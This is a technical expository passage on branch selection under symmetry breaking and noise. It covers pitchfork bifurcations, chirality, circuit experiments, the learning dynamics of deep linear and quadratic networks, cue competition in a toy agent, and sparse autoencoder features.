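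Sweeping a parameter can itself bias the choice of branch. Zhang, Gong and Oh (2012), in *Intrinsic Dynamical Fluctuation Assisted Symmetry Breaking in Adiabatic Following*, studied a frictionless system whose equilibrium moves as a parameter changes. A state exactly at equilibrium would not move, so a state that follows the equilibrium must be slightly off it. In their model, the state is always off to the same side as the system nears the bifurcation. This offset shrinks in proportion to the speed of the sweep but still determines the branch. In a simulation with a speed of only 10⁻⁶, raising the parameter led to the left branch, and lowering it again, through a second bifurcation, led to the right one.

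This is only an apparent counterexample to Curie's principle. The two branches are symmetric partners, but the model's equations are unchanged only if one reflects the position and reverses time together, and sweeping the parameter in one direction breaks that combined symmetry. The pitchfork equation with h = 0 has no such offset, because its central equilibrium stays at zero.

### Handed molecules and electronic circuits

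Whether a tiny bias or much larger noise decides the outcome became an important question in research on the origin of life. Many molecules exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from the left-handed, or L, forms of amino acids. If each form of a molecule promotes its own production and suppresses the other, an even mixture can become unstable. One form then takes over, and chance may determine which. Abbas (2026), in *Energy-fed commitment*, cites the random handedness of sodium chlorate crystals as the classic demonstration.

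For amino acids, the weak neutral current is also a candidate for h. It is an effect of the weak nuclear force, which is not the same in a mirror, and it gives the two forms very slightly different energies. The difference is so small that researchers had thought it irrelevant. Kondepudi and Nelson (1985), in *Weak neutral currents and the origin of biomolecular chirality*, argued that a systematic influence no stronger than this could determine the dominant form over about 15,000 years. They also cited calculations by Mason and Tranter in which the weak neutral current favours the L forms.

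The formula for a slow sweep makes this less surprising. Random molecular events average out in a large system, so the noise falls roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of molecules. The ratio of bias to accumulated noise is then proportional to h√N/μ^(1/4). If the bias became a thousand times weaker, a million times as many molecules would restore the odds. So would a sweep 10¹² times slower, which suggests that system size matters more than sweep speed. Such a weak bias could therefore have been decisive under the right conditions. The formula does not establish whether the early Earth provided a large enough, well-mixed body of water with no stronger bias, and some chemists doubt that the effect ever mattered.

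The mathematics of selection is easier to test because an electronic circuit can obey almost the same equation. In the experiments Moss describes, his laboratory built a circuit to match the equation under study and fed it filtered noise. The filter set how long each fluctuation lasted, and a computer digitized and averaged the output voltages.

In *Branch selectivity at a pitchfork bifurcation in the presence of noise*, Hanggi, Moss and McClintock (1986) applied this method to a circuit that changed from one stable state to two as a control parameter rose at a constant rate. They biased the circuit by giving the noise a nonzero mean. This mean was small compared with the variance of the noise, so neither the bias nor the random fluctuations clearly dominated. They measured how the probability distribution of the circuit's state changed during the sweep, which they describe as the first such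 measurement on a physical system. They used these distributions to calculate the probability of each branch, and compared the results with the theory that Kondepudi and others had developed for molecular handedness.

*Branch selectivity at the bifurcation of a bistable system with external noise* (1985) reports that measurements of this type agree well with the theory and that a single time scale applies to all such processes. This is expected from the linear calculation, because the width of its bell-curve weight depends only on the sweep speed.

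Real noise is never perfectly white, meaning that its value at one moment is always correlated with its value just before. Kondepudi, Moss and McClintock (1986), in *Branch selection in the presence of coloured noise*, varied how long this correlation lasted and found that the duration had little influence on which branch the circuit took. The linear calculation suggests that this is because the system adds up the noise over a period of about 1/√μ, so the details of much shorter fluctuations hardly matter. The circuits are good evidence that the theory of branch selection works in a physical device that its designers did not tune to perfect symmetry, although they cannot show what happened on the early Earth.

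### When the choice is arbitrary

A choice between branches is arbitrary only if the bias is small compared with the spread of starting positions or the accumulated noise. For a system that starts on the hump, h/r must be much smaller than s. For a slow sweep, h√(2π/μ) must be much smaller than σ(π/μ)^(1/4). In both cases, keeping the odds between 45% and 55% requires the first quantity to be less than about 0.13 times the second. For a slow sweep with σ = μ = 0.01, this limits the bias h to about 0.0002, or 2% of the noise strength.

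Whether a bias is negligible depends on more than its size. The same h can leave the two branches almost equally likely in a fast sweep and make one of them nearly certain in a slow sweep. In a trained agent, h might be a slight advantage of one cue over another, such as colour over shape in a maze. Its effect would depend on how widely the initial weights vary and how noisy training is.

A small bias is also hard to detect from outcomes. An experimenter needs about 1,200 independent runs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 54% probability from an even one at the usual 5% significance level. If a few dozen training runs divide roughly evenly between two goals, chance plays a large part in the choice, but a modest bias may still be present.

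## Deep linear networks: what the data fix and what chance fixes

The bias h is rarely exactly zero in a physical system, but it can be in a neural network, because a parameter symmetry holds for any training data. This is easiest to see in linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add. Stacking linear layers does not let a network compute any new functions, but it makes the training equations nonlinear. Theorists can often solve these equations exactly, and the solutions show which features of a trained network depend on the data and which depend on the random initial weights.

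### Two weights with weight decay

The smallest example has two weights, a and b, and turns an input x into the output abx. Suppose the right answer is to multiply the input by a positive number s, and let the loss be

L = (ab − s)²/2 + λ(a² + b²)/2.

The first term is the error. The second is weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, with strength λ. Gradient flow gives

da/dt = b(s − ab) − λa, db/dt = a(s − ab) − λb.

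If a and b start out equal, they change at the same rate and stay equal. Their common value w then obeys

dw/dt = (s − λ)w − w³,

which is exactly the pitchfork equation with r = s − λ. If weight decay is stronger than s, both weights shrink to zero and so does the output. If it is weaker, there are two branches, w = √(s − λ) and w = −√(s − λ). With s = 1 and λ = 0.36, the network ends at a = b = 0.8 or at a = b = −0.8. Both products are 0.64, so both networks multiply their input by 0.64.

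Unequal initial weights lead to the same two outcomes. As in the two-weight network of Chemnitz and colleagues, the sum a + b never changes sign. Weight decay also shrinks the difference a² − b² at the rate 2λ until the weights have equal size, so a positive initial sum leads to 0.8 and a negative one to −0.8. If the initial weights are independent normal draws with mean zero, each outcome has a probability of one half. No training data could shift these odds, because flipping both signs leaves the whole loss unchanged. The choice is arbitrary, and the network computes the same function either way.

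Without weight decay, doubling a and halving b leaves the loss unchanged, which is why their network had whole curves of solutions. Weight decay removes that freedom and leaves only the sign flip. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) describes the same reduction in larger linear networks. The next layer can undo any invertible mixing of the hidden units when there is no weight decay, but with weight decay only rotations and reflections of those units leave the loss unchanged.

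In *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, Ziyin and Ueda (2022) proved that a linear network with one hidden layer and one output starts to learn exactly when weight decay drops below the strength of the correlation between input and output. In their experiment this happened at a weight decay of about 0.45, and the weights grew as the square root of the distance below the threshold, as in a pitchfork bifurcation. With more hidden layers the change is abrupt, because the all-zero state remains a local minimum however weak the weight decay is.

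### Patterns in order of strength

With many inputs and outputs, the weights of each layer form a matrix, and a network with one hidden layer computes W₂W₁x. The map it should learn is also a matrix, C. The singular value decomposition splits any matrix into separate patterns:

C = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each pattern takes the part of the input along a direction v, multiplies it by a strength s (the singular value), and outputs the result along a direction u. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. For example, a map that triples the first input and leaves the second unchanged has two patterns, with strengths 3 and 1.

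Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, used this decomposition to explain why training often stalls for a long time and then improves suddenly. They assumed whitened inputs, meaning that the inputs are uncorrelated and vary equally. They also chose special starting weights, in which each pattern has its own combination of hidden units. The patterns then do not interact, and each one obeys the two-weight equations with λ = 0. If a = b, the product q = ab follows

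dq/dt = 2q(s − q),

an S-shaped curve that rises from its small initial value q₀ to s. It reaches half of s after a time of

t = ln((s − q₀)/q₀)/(2s),

so stronger patterns come first. With strengths 3 and 1 and q₀ = 10⁻⁶, the strong pattern reaches half its strength at t ≈ 2.5 and the weak one at t ≈ 6.9. At t ≈ 2.5 the weak pattern is still at only 0.00014. The loss therefore falls in two steps with a plateau in between, during which the weights are close to a saddle.

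To test the theory without the special starting weights, Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network from small random weights. The data were 32 perpendicular inputs, each paired with 1,000 features generated by a branching tree. The network learned the patterns in the predicted order and close to the predicted times. A network with tanh units did much the same, though the researchers thought this agreement probably depended on the task.

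Weight decay gives each pattern its own pitchfork, with r equal to the pattern's strength minus λ. In the example with strengths 3 and 1, λ = 2 reduces the strong pattern to a strength of 1 and suppresses the weak one entirely. As weight decay falls, the network acquires one pattern after another, which Ladewig and colleagues call a cascade. Each change is continuous in networks with one hidden layer and abrupt in deeper ones.

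Besides the order, the data can determine the function the network learns. According to the survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), every equilibrium of such a network that is not a global minimum is a saddle, so there are no suboptimal local minima where training could get stuck. If the inputs vary in every direction, only one input-output matrix minimizes the error. Two sufficiently wide networks that both reach a global minimum therefore compute the same function, whatever their random seeds.

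A hidden layer with too few units cannot represent every pattern. Chance usually doesn't affect which patterns it learns, because a layer of N units learns the N strongest. Saxe and colleagues note that any other selection is an unstable equilibrium. A network with one hidden unit could in principle represent the pattern of strength 1 forever and never learn the pattern of strength 3, but the slightest trace of the stronger pattern in its weights would grow until it replaced the weaker one.

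### Random starts and the first saddle

The special starting weights used by Saxe and colleagues already match the patterns in the data. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) studied training from ordinary random weights, each drawn independently from a normal distribution.

How a deep linear network trains depends on the size of its initial weights. Suppose each hidden layer has w units and each initial weight has variance w^(−γ). If γ = 2 and w = 100, a typical weight is about 0.01. Jacot and colleagues proved that when γ is less than 1, a wide network starts very close to a global minimum and far from any saddle. It then moves straight to that minimum, without plateaus in the loss. When γ is greater than 1, the network starts very close to the saddle where all weights are zero and far from any global minimum.

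To study small initial weights, they kept the width fixed and multiplied the weights by a factor α that shrinks to zero. Their main tool is a symmetry in which rotating a hidden layer's outputs and reversing the rotation before the next layer leaves the network's function unchanged. Gradient flow preserves this symmetry, so rotating the initial weights rotates the entire training path. With one hidden unit, the only such transformations are the identity and the sign flip, which give the two branches of the pitchfork. With two hidden units, they include every rotation of a circle, so the equivalent solutions form rings, like the directions in which a stick can bend.

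Their Theorem 2 describes how training leaves the first saddle. It assumes that one pattern in the gradient of the loss at zero is stronger than all the others. In the limit of small α, the network then follows the path of a network with a single unit in each hidden layer. The path is deterministic except for a rotation of the hidden units, which depends on the random start.

In a network with one hidden layer, the rotation comes from the random initial weights. While the weights are small, their fastest-growing part belongs to the strongest pattern. The sum of a hidden unit's incoming weight along v₁ and its outgoing weight along u₁ grows as e^(s₁t) for every unit, so the units keep their initial proportions. A unit whose sum starts twice as large as another's ends up with twice the share of the pattern, and a unit whose sum starts negative stays negative. Chance thus determines which units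 carry the pattern set by the data, and with which signs.

For networks with up to three weight matrices, the proof covers almost every random start. For deeper ones, it guarantees the result only with a probability of at least one half. Jacot and colleagues could not rule out that training gets stuck at the first saddle or at one connected to it, rather than learning another pattern first, but they conjectured that the true probability is 1. Leaving the saddle takes time proportional to ln(1/α) with two weight matrices, as in the pitchfork, and to α^(−(L−2)) with L > 2 matrices. With four, a start ten times smaller makes the wait a hundred times longer.

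They conjectured that the later steps are similar. Training would move from saddle to saddle, adding patterns along the way, until it reached a minimum, and again only a rotation of the hidden units would depend on chance. In these saddle-to-saddle dynamics, the loss plateaus at each saddle. In one run, a network with four weight matrices filled in the missing entries of a 10-by-10 matrix made of three patterns, and the loss had three plateaus. The conjecture was hard to prove because the network might approach the second saddle from an unlucky direction, and because in deeper networks the loss has a more complicated shape around the later saddles than around the first.

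Mathematicians have since proved the sequence in simpler cases. *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow* (2025) proves it for matrix factorization, a close relative of the linear network with one hidden layer, under a general class of small initializations. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, prove it for networks with one hidden layer and whitened inputs, and credit earlier work with the same mechanism. Their outgoing weights start at zero, and their incoming weights start random but perpendicular and of equal size. If ρ is the scale of the initial weights, then in the limit of small ρ, the network at time c·ln(1/ρ) has learned every pattern stronger than 1/(2c) and none of the weaker ones, as long as the hidden layer has room for those patterns.

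The network's directions line up with those of the data while the loss is still at its initial value, so here too the outcome takes shape before any visible change. If the hidden layer has more units than the data have patterns, the incoming weights keep a component that depends on the random initialization. This component responds only to inputs that the target map sends to zero, and it has no effect on the output.

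For deeper networks with ordinary random starts, the full sequence is still unproved. In *The Accuracy Well*, Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky (2026) rely on Theorem 2 with the same probabilities. They say that what happens after the first pattern remains open, because training might stop at an equilibrium with too few patterns.

Nonlinear networks leave the first saddle in a similar way. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, studied deep networks with a single output and smooth activations such as tanh. If the target has some linear correlation with the inputs, the network's output first grows along one direction that the data determine. Several features of the target may contribute to this direction, in proportions that do not depend on the random seed.

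When the data don't fully determine the map, the initial weights can affect the final function, although in the known examples their size matters more than their random details. Jacot and colleagues trained networks to recover a 30-by-30 matrix consisting of one pattern from 20% of its entries. Networks with large initial weights fitted the known entries but predicted the missing ones no better than guessing zero for all of them. With small initial weights, the error on the missing entries came close to zero. The designer chooses the size of the initial weights, so the random seed does not cause this difference.

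### Equal strengths

Theorem 2 assumes that one pattern is stronger than all the others. This is almost always true for data without special structure, but a symmetric task can produce exact ties. For instance, the map that copies its input treats all directions alike, so all its patterns have a strength of 1. One might expect the network to learn one of them first, at random.

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, show that it need not. They consider a network with one hidden layer, initial weights of size ε, and several patterns that share the greatest strength s₁. When the weights along these patterns reach ordinary size, those along the next pattern, of strength s′, are still only of order ε^(1 − s′/s₁). With strengths 3 and 1 and ε = 0.001, that is about 0.01. The gap in timing thus comes from differences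 in strength, and tied patterns grow at the same rate. (In other architectures the gap opens between units instead, and the random start then matters more.)

In simulations, Zhang and colleagues gave a linear network with 100 hidden units three patterns to learn. When the patterns differed in strength, the loss had several plateaus. When they were equally strong, the loss had only the first plateau, and the network went from no patterns to all three without stopping in between.

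The random start can still give one direction a small lead. In the copying task, a direction whose initial weights are ten times larger than another's reaches half strength about 2.3 units of time earlier. With many hidden units, the random differences tend to average out and the leads are small. The lead is also temporary, since a network with enough hidden units ends up copying everything, so a tie alone does not force it to choose between directions.

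### One hidden unit for two patterns

A tie does force a choice if the network has no room for all the tied patterns. The smallest example has two inputs, two outputs and one hidden unit, and the task is to copy both inputs to the outputs. The hidden unit can pass on only one number. Let v be the list of its two incoming weights and u the list of its two outgoing weights. With whitened inputs, the loss is

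L = ‖uvᵀ − I‖²/2,

where I is the 2-by-2 identity matrix and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. If all weights are zero, the loss is 1. The best the network can do is to copy the part of the input that lies along one direction and drop the rest, which gives a loss of 0.5. Every direction does equally well.

Gradient flow gives

du/dt = v − |v|²u, dv/dt = u − |u|²v.

While the weights are small, the last term in each equation is negligible, so the sum u + v grows as e^t and the difference u − v shrinks as e^(−t). The sum keeps its direction as it grows, so the network learns the sum's initial direction. This holds exactly throughout training if u and v start with equal lengths. Otherwise, the direction turns by a small angle proportional to the square of the initial weights' size.

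Once the difference has died away, u and v are both equal to a single vector z, which follows

dz/dt = z − |z|²z.

This is the equation of the bending stick with r = 1. The length of z grows to 1, and z can end up anywhere on the ring.

Suppose that u starts at an angle of 50° and v at 10°, both with length 0.01. Their sum u₀ + v₀ points at 30°. After about 4 units of time the weights are halfway to full length, and in the end both u and v are (0.866, 0.5). The network's map is then

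| | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| Input (1, 0) | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Input (0, 1) | 0.43 | 0.25 |

The trained network copies an input that points at 30° perfectly and returns zero for one that points at 120°. If the initial weights are turned by 90°, so that their sum points at 120°, the trained network instead copies the 120° input and returns zero for the 30° one. The loss is 0.5 in both cases, and the training data don't favor either outcome.

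Here chance affects which function the network learns. Rotating the inputs and outputs together leaves the copying task unchanged but turns one trained network into a different one. This rotation is a task symmetry, whereas the rotations in Theorem 2 act on the hidden units and are parameter symmetries. This network also has a parameter symmetry, flipping the signs of both u and v, so starts at 30° and 210° lead to the same function.

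The learned direction can also affect the network's decisions. Suppose the input (1, 0) stands for class 1 and (0, 1) for class 2, and the larger output is the network's answer. The network that learned 30° assigns both inputs to class 1, because the first output is larger in both rows of the table. The same happens for any direction between 0° and 45°, while any direction between 45° and 90° puts both inputs in class 2. Between 90° and 180°, the network classifies both inputs correctly. Since a small normal random start makes all directions equally likely, half of all seeds produce a network that classifies both inputs correctly, a quarter produce one that puts both in class 1, and a quarter produce one that puts both in class 2.

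With many classes, the same kind of accident may not affect decisions. Gusev and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer that had to match each of p inputs to its own output, so all patterns again had equal strength. They let the number of hidden units grow in a fixed proportion to p. With a probability that tends to 1 as the network grows, accuracy rose to 100% and stayed there, even when there were fewer hidden units than classes and an exact fit was impossible. The hidden layer still has to drop some directions, and the choice depends on the seed. But each input sends a sizeable signal to its correct output and only small random amounts to the others, so the largest output is almost always the right one.

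The one-unit network is also sensitive to any difference in strength between the two patterns. Suppose their strengths are 1 and 0.99, and u and v start out equal and point at 30°. The tangent of the angle shrinks as e^(−0.01t). After 10 units of time, when the loss has nearly levelled off, the direction has turned only to about 28°, and the random start still largely determines the function. After 500 units, the angle is about 0.2°, and the network has learned the stronger pattern. Martin and colleagues found that the gap between strengths controls the speed of alignment in larger networks too, and their proof of what a narrow network finally learns assumes such a gap.

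Unlike the branches of a pitchfork, the individual points on the ring are not attractors, so any inequality between the patterns, however small, eventually overrides the direction chosen by chance. That direction lasts only if the patterns are exactly tied or training stops early.

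## Competition between units and between cues

In a linear network with enough hidden units, equally strong patterns grow together, and a small random lead makes no lasting difference. Growth from a small start is exponential, which preserves the ratio between them. If growth is faster than exponential, whichever starts ahead outgrows the rest, so a small random difference at the start can determine which hidden unit or input feature the network relies on.

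### When the leader pulls away

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this kind of growth with the equation dv/dt = v². Dividing by v² gives d(1/v)/dt = −1, so 1/v falls at a constant rate and

v(t) = 1/(1/v₀ − t),

where v₀ is the starting value. The solution becomes infinite at t = 1/v₀, although in a network other terms stop the growth before then. Two units that start at 0.010 and 0.009 would become infinite at t = 100 and t ≈ 111. At t = 99 the leader reaches 1, while the other is still at 0.08. Under exponential growth it would be at 0.9 by the time the leader reached 1.

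Smaller starting values widen the gap. If both are ten times smaller, the second unit is only at 0.009 when the first reaches 1. If the starting values are very close to each other, there may still be no clear winner. From 0.0100 and 0.0099, for example, the second unit is at 0.5 when the first reaches 1.

Zhang and colleagues' Proposition 5 extends this to networks in which each unit's response is quadratic in its incoming weights. Unit i has a list of incoming weights uᵢ and one outgoing weight vᵢ, and it contributes vᵢuᵢᵀZ(x)uᵢ to the output, where Z(x) is a matrix computed from the input. While all weights are small, they approximately follow

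dvᵢ/dt = uᵢᵀΣuᵢ, duᵢ/dt = 2vᵢΣuᵢ,

where Σ is the average of Z(x) multiplied by the correct output. The proposition assumes that Σ is symmetric and has both positive and negative eigenvalues, and that the initial weights are independent normal draws with a small standard deviation ε. When the weights of one unit reach ordinary size, those of all the others are then still of order ε, with probability 1.

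The derivation reduces each unit's equations to a single equation whose solution, like that of dv/dt = v², becomes infinite after a finite time. This time is of order 1/ε, and it differs between units by amounts of the same order, so the other units are still much smaller when the fastest one reaches ordinary size. The unit with the shortest time wins, and that time depends on both the direction and the size of its initial weights. The argument relies on orders of magnitude and covers only the escape from the first saddle, but Zhang and colleagues expect later steps to work in the same way.

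The main application is linear self-attention, a simplified form of the mechanism language models use to combine information from different positions in a text. Its units are attention heads. In one simulation, a model with ten heads received 32 examples of a random linear rule and had to apply the rule to a new input. The loss fell in two steps. On the plateau between them, one head had large weights and the other nine had weights close to zero. By the end, two heads had large weights.

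Adding heads shortened the plateaus, as the theory predicts, because the largest of many random starting values tend to be close together. Adding units to a linear network had little effect. Making the patterns in the data equally strong removed the later plateaus in a linear network but only shortened the plateaus in self-attention, because the random differences between heads remained.

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that this mechanism also operates, perhaps more strongly, when the response depends on a higher power of the weights, and the results of a simulation with cubic units were consistent with this. The mechanism does not apply to the early growth of a tanh network, which separates directions in the data instead of units, because a tanh unit is almost linear when its weights are small.

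### Interchangeable units

Swapping hidden units does not change a network's function, so it doesn't matter whether chance assigns a feature to unit 3 or unit 7, as long as some unit has it. According to *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026), separate training runs often produce essentially the same features in a layer and differ mainly in which unit has which feature.

In *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, Wang (2026) deliberately changed which unit won. A ReLU unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if this is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying its outgoing weight by ten and dividing its incoming weights by ten leaves its contribution unchanged. But this rescaling affects training, because a unit with a large outgoing weight and small incoming weights changes direction much faster. Wang started eight ReLU units with the same direction and contribution,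 and trained them to reproduce a single target unit.

When all eight units had the same balance of weights, they contributed equally. When one had a much larger outgoing weight and the others had the opposite imbalance, that unit learned the target and the contributions of the other seven shrank to zero. Both networks learned the same function. Wang proved this result for normally distributed inputs, a sufficiently large imbalance and a starting direction within 60° of the target. In the proof, a lead can also last because the fast unit, as it fits the target, removes the error that would have kept the others learning, so they stop before they catch up.

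Competition can also occur inside a unit. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, studied networks that learn operations such as addition on a clock. Each neuron starts with a mixture of wave patterns of different frequencies and ends with only one. For addition, the frequency that dominates at the start wins. If the initialization favours none, each is equally likely to win. But with many neurons, the random choices cover all the frequencies, and the combined output is correct. The training data also included every possible pair of numbers, so there were no unfamiliar inputs on which two seeds could disagree.

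Sometimes the arbitrary selection affects the learned function only temporarily. Zhang and colleagues trained a network of quadratic units to compute x₁² + x₂², which is the same in every direction. The first successful unit can therefore point in any direction, depending on the random start, and during the plateau networks trained from different seeds compute different functions. A second unit then learns the perpendicular direction, and the networks compute the same function.

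### Two cues that always agree

The accident can last if the competitors are features of the input and the training data never separate them. A small worked model, not an experiment, shows how. Suppose an agent has to turn right or left, and both the colour and the shape of a sign indicate the correct direction. The colour cue x₁ and the shape cue x₂ are each +1 for right and −1 for left, and in training they always agree. The network outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, which should equal their common value, so the loss is

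(1 − w₁ − w₂)²/2.

The training loss is zero whenever the weights on the two cues sum to 1 (w₁ + w₂ = 1), so relying on colour alone, on shape alone or on any such mixture of the two fits the training data equally well.

Let each cue reach the output through its own chain of L weights. If all the weights in a chain start at the same positive value uᵢ, they stay equal, and wᵢ = uᵢᴸ. Writing e for the remaining error 1 − w₁ − w₂, gradient flow gives

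duᵢ/dt = e·uᵢᴸ⁻¹.

The two chains compete because they share the same error. Once one cue has reduced the error to zero, the other stops growing. Researchers call this gradient starvation, which *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) describes as one predictive feature inhibiting the learning of another.

For L = 2, dividing by uᵢ gives d(ln uᵢ)/dt = e for both cues. Since ln u₁ and ln u₂ rise by the same amount, the ratio u₁/u₂ stays constant. If uᵢ starts 1% larger for colour than for shape, the final weights have a ratio of 1.01² ≈ 1.02, so colour ends with 50.5% of the total weight and shape with 49.5%.

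For L = 3, dividing by uᵢ² gives d(1/uᵢ)/dt = −e, so the difference 1/u₂ − 1/u₁ is conserved. While the weights are small, e is close to 1 and each cue follows dv/dt = v². If colour (u₁) starts at 0.0101 and shape (u₂) at 0.0100, the difference is 100 − 99.01 = 0.99. Training ends when u₁³ + u₂³ = 1. With the difference still at 0.99, this gives u₁ ≈ 0.96 and u₂ ≈ 0.49, so the final weights u₁³ and u₂³ are about 0.88 and 0.12.

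If the starting values are ten times smaller, the reciprocals differ by 9.9. The shape value u₂ ends at about 0.09, and its cube is less than 0.001. The table shows the final shares of colour and shape when colour always starts 1% ahead.

| Starting values | L = 2 | L = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.101 and 0.100 | 50.5 to 49.5 | 56 to 44 |
| 0.0101 and 0.0100 | 50.5 to 49.5 | 88 to 12 |
| 0.00101 and 0.00100 | 50.5 to 49.5 | 99.9 to 0.1 |

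All six networks behave identically in training. Suppose the agent then meets a sign whose colour indicates right and whose shape indicates left. The output, w₁ − w₂, is positive in all six networks, so an agent that turns right on positive outputs follows the colour. With L = 2 the output is 0.01, and a shape cue just over 2% stronger than usual would reverse the decision. With L = 3 and starting values near 0.01, the shape cue would have to be more than seven times stronger.

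If the two starting values are independent draws from the same distribution, each cue leads in half of all runs. Swapping the cues leaves the training task unchanged, but unlike swapping hidden units, it changes what the agent does when the cues disagree. The choice between cues can determine an agent's goal, for example if the cues are two objects that always appear together in training.

Chance also matters with L = 2, even though growth preserves the initial lead without amplifying it. Random starting values can easily differ by much more than 1%. If one cue starts three times as high as the other, it ends with nine times the weight, or 90% of the total. In a wide network, however, each cue has many paths to the output. With L = 2, the random differences between these paths tend to average out, while with L = 3 the few largest starting values matter most.

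Weight decay makes the choice more extreme when L = 3. If the penalty adds −λuᵢ to each rate of change, the difference 1/u₂ − 1/u₁ grows as e^(λt) instead of staying constant, and the weaker cue eventually vanishes. Two cues that start exactly equal stay equal, but any lead grows, as it does near the unstable state of a pitchfork. This assumes that λ is smaller than the starting values, because stronger weight decay would shrink both cues to zero from the outset. When L = 2, the ratio of the two cues stays constant even with weight decay.

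Real cues are seldom equally easy to learn. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which image classifiers often relied on texture instead of shape, and earlier work in which linear networks with two types of input first learned to use only the one that was faster to learn. In the worked model, multiplying a cue's strength by s multiplies its growth rate by s. Suppose colour is 5% stronger than shape but starts at 0.009, 10% below shape's 0.010. With L = 2, colour overtakes shape and provides 56% of the output, whereas with L = 3, shape provides 99.7%.

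For L = 3 and small starting values, the cue with the larger product of strength and starting value wins. Colour is 1.05 times as strong as shape but starts at 0.9 times shape's value, so its product is only 0.945 times shape's and it loses. Shrinking both starting values by the same factor doesn't change the result. For L = 2, the stronger cue's advantage builds up throughout the period of growth, and smaller starting values prolong that period. Smaller initial weights can therefore make the outcome depend more on the data when L = 2 but still leave it to chance when L = 3.

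The model omits several features of ordinary networks, in which the cues share hidden units, the weights in a chain start out unequal, and the network has to extract colour and shape from an image before it can use them. The percentages are therefore not predictions for trained agents. Experiments that vary the seed could test whether real agents with ambiguous cues split in this way.

### Early winners in a sparse autoencoder

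Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery*, looked for early winners in a network trained on real text, and linked them to a pitchfork bifurcation. The theory concerns a simple statistical model that represents a network's internal states by K prototypes, each at the centre of a round cloud of points. All the clouds have the same precision β, which is one divided by their variance. At low precision, the best arrangement puts every prototype at the average of the data. The curvature of the loss for pulling the prototypes apart, along a direction in which the data have variance σ², is

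(β/K)(1 − βσ²).

As the precision β rises, the prototypes first separate along the direction of greatest variance, in a supercritical pitchfork bifurcation at β = 1/(largest variance). If the largest variance is 4, for example, the critical precision is 0.25. The data determine the direction of separation, but small initial differences and noise determine which way each prototype moves along it.

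To test whether individual features form at such a moment, Yang trained sparse autoencoders on the internal states of Pythia-160M, a small language model. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild another network's internal states from a large set of features, using only a few at a time. Yang's main version had 2,048 features, with 64 active for each token (a word or part of a word).

For each feature, Yang took the 100 tokens that activated it most and measured its purity, the share of those tokens that belong to the most common part of speech among them. A feature that responds only to nouns has a purity of 1, while a feature whose activation doesn't depend on part of speech has a purity of about 0.22.

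A feature's purity after 1,000 of the 20,000 training steps had a rank correlation of 0.41 with its final purity, averaged over three seeds. The 10% of features with the highest purity at that point had an average final purity of 0.82, compared with 0.47 for the lowest 10%. In one seed, the average over all active features was 0.58. The correlation persisted when Yang compared only features that respond to similarly common words, so frequent words such as "the" do not explain it. It ranged from 0.26 to 0.41 for dictionaries of 256 to 8,192 features.

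These results show that one can predict fairly early which features will end up with high purity, but not that the seed alone causes the outcome. Purity near the start of training did not predict the winners, since the correlation was only 0.03 at step 46 and began to rise around the bifurcation, which Yang places at step 261. The order of the data, the structure of the language model's states, or something else in the initial weights might still determine them. One could test this by training again from the same initial weights with the data in a different order, or by altering a feature's initial weights as Wang did.

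The link to the pitchfork is also indirect, because the critical precision is a property of the prototypes, not of the autoencoder's loss. Yang proves that directions chosen near the bifurcation persist for a time if the features interact weakly and start well above the noise, but the theory does not predict the value 0.41. The features also kept changing, since the correlation reached 0.88 only at step 10,000. The features of a sparse autoencoder are interchangeable, so even if chance alone determined which features came to respond to nouns, swapping them would not change the reconstruction.

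In another experiment, Yang trained small transformers on addition with remainders. The prototypes passed their critical precision at about step 37, but test accuracy did not jump until about step 8,900. Passing the critical precision did not guarantee that the network would learn the general rule, since three runs without weight decay passed it just as early but had still not generalized after 50,000 steps.

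### Parameter symmetry as an organizing principle

In *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems*, Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that breaking and restoring symmetries among a network's parameters primarily determines when the network learns abruptly, how complex a function it learns and what internal representations it forms. For example, if all the hidden units in a layer have identical weights, swapping any two leaves the weights unchanged, and the layer can do no more than a single unit. When two units become different, the symmetry between them breaks and the network can represent more.

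Their evidence on abrupt learning comes from a network that started with small, nearly identical weights and learned to imitate another network. The loss dropped roughly when pairs of neurons moved apart, and levelled off in between. On complexity, they found that when training used weight decay or random batches, adding neurons beyond a certain width no longer increased the dimension of the internal representation. They interpret this as a limit on how many different neurons can survive, and prove such a limit in a special case.

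In an ordinary image classifier, the internal representations of different images from the same class become almost identical late in training. When Ziyin and colleagues removed the network's symmetries, clear differences within each class remained. This intervention is stronger evidence of cause than a coincidence in time, although removing the symmetries may also have changed training in other ways.

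Ziyin and colleagues acknowledge that symmetry may be neither sufficient nor necessary, since most of their examples also need weight decay or noise, and some of the same phenomena can occur without symmetry. They suggest that a more general principle, such as topology, might lie behind it. Zhang and colleagues regard their theory as conditional support for the hypothesis. A network moves from saddle to saddle only if it starts near a state in which it acts like a narrower network and leaves each saddle along a path of such states. Tanh networks probably don't do this in general.

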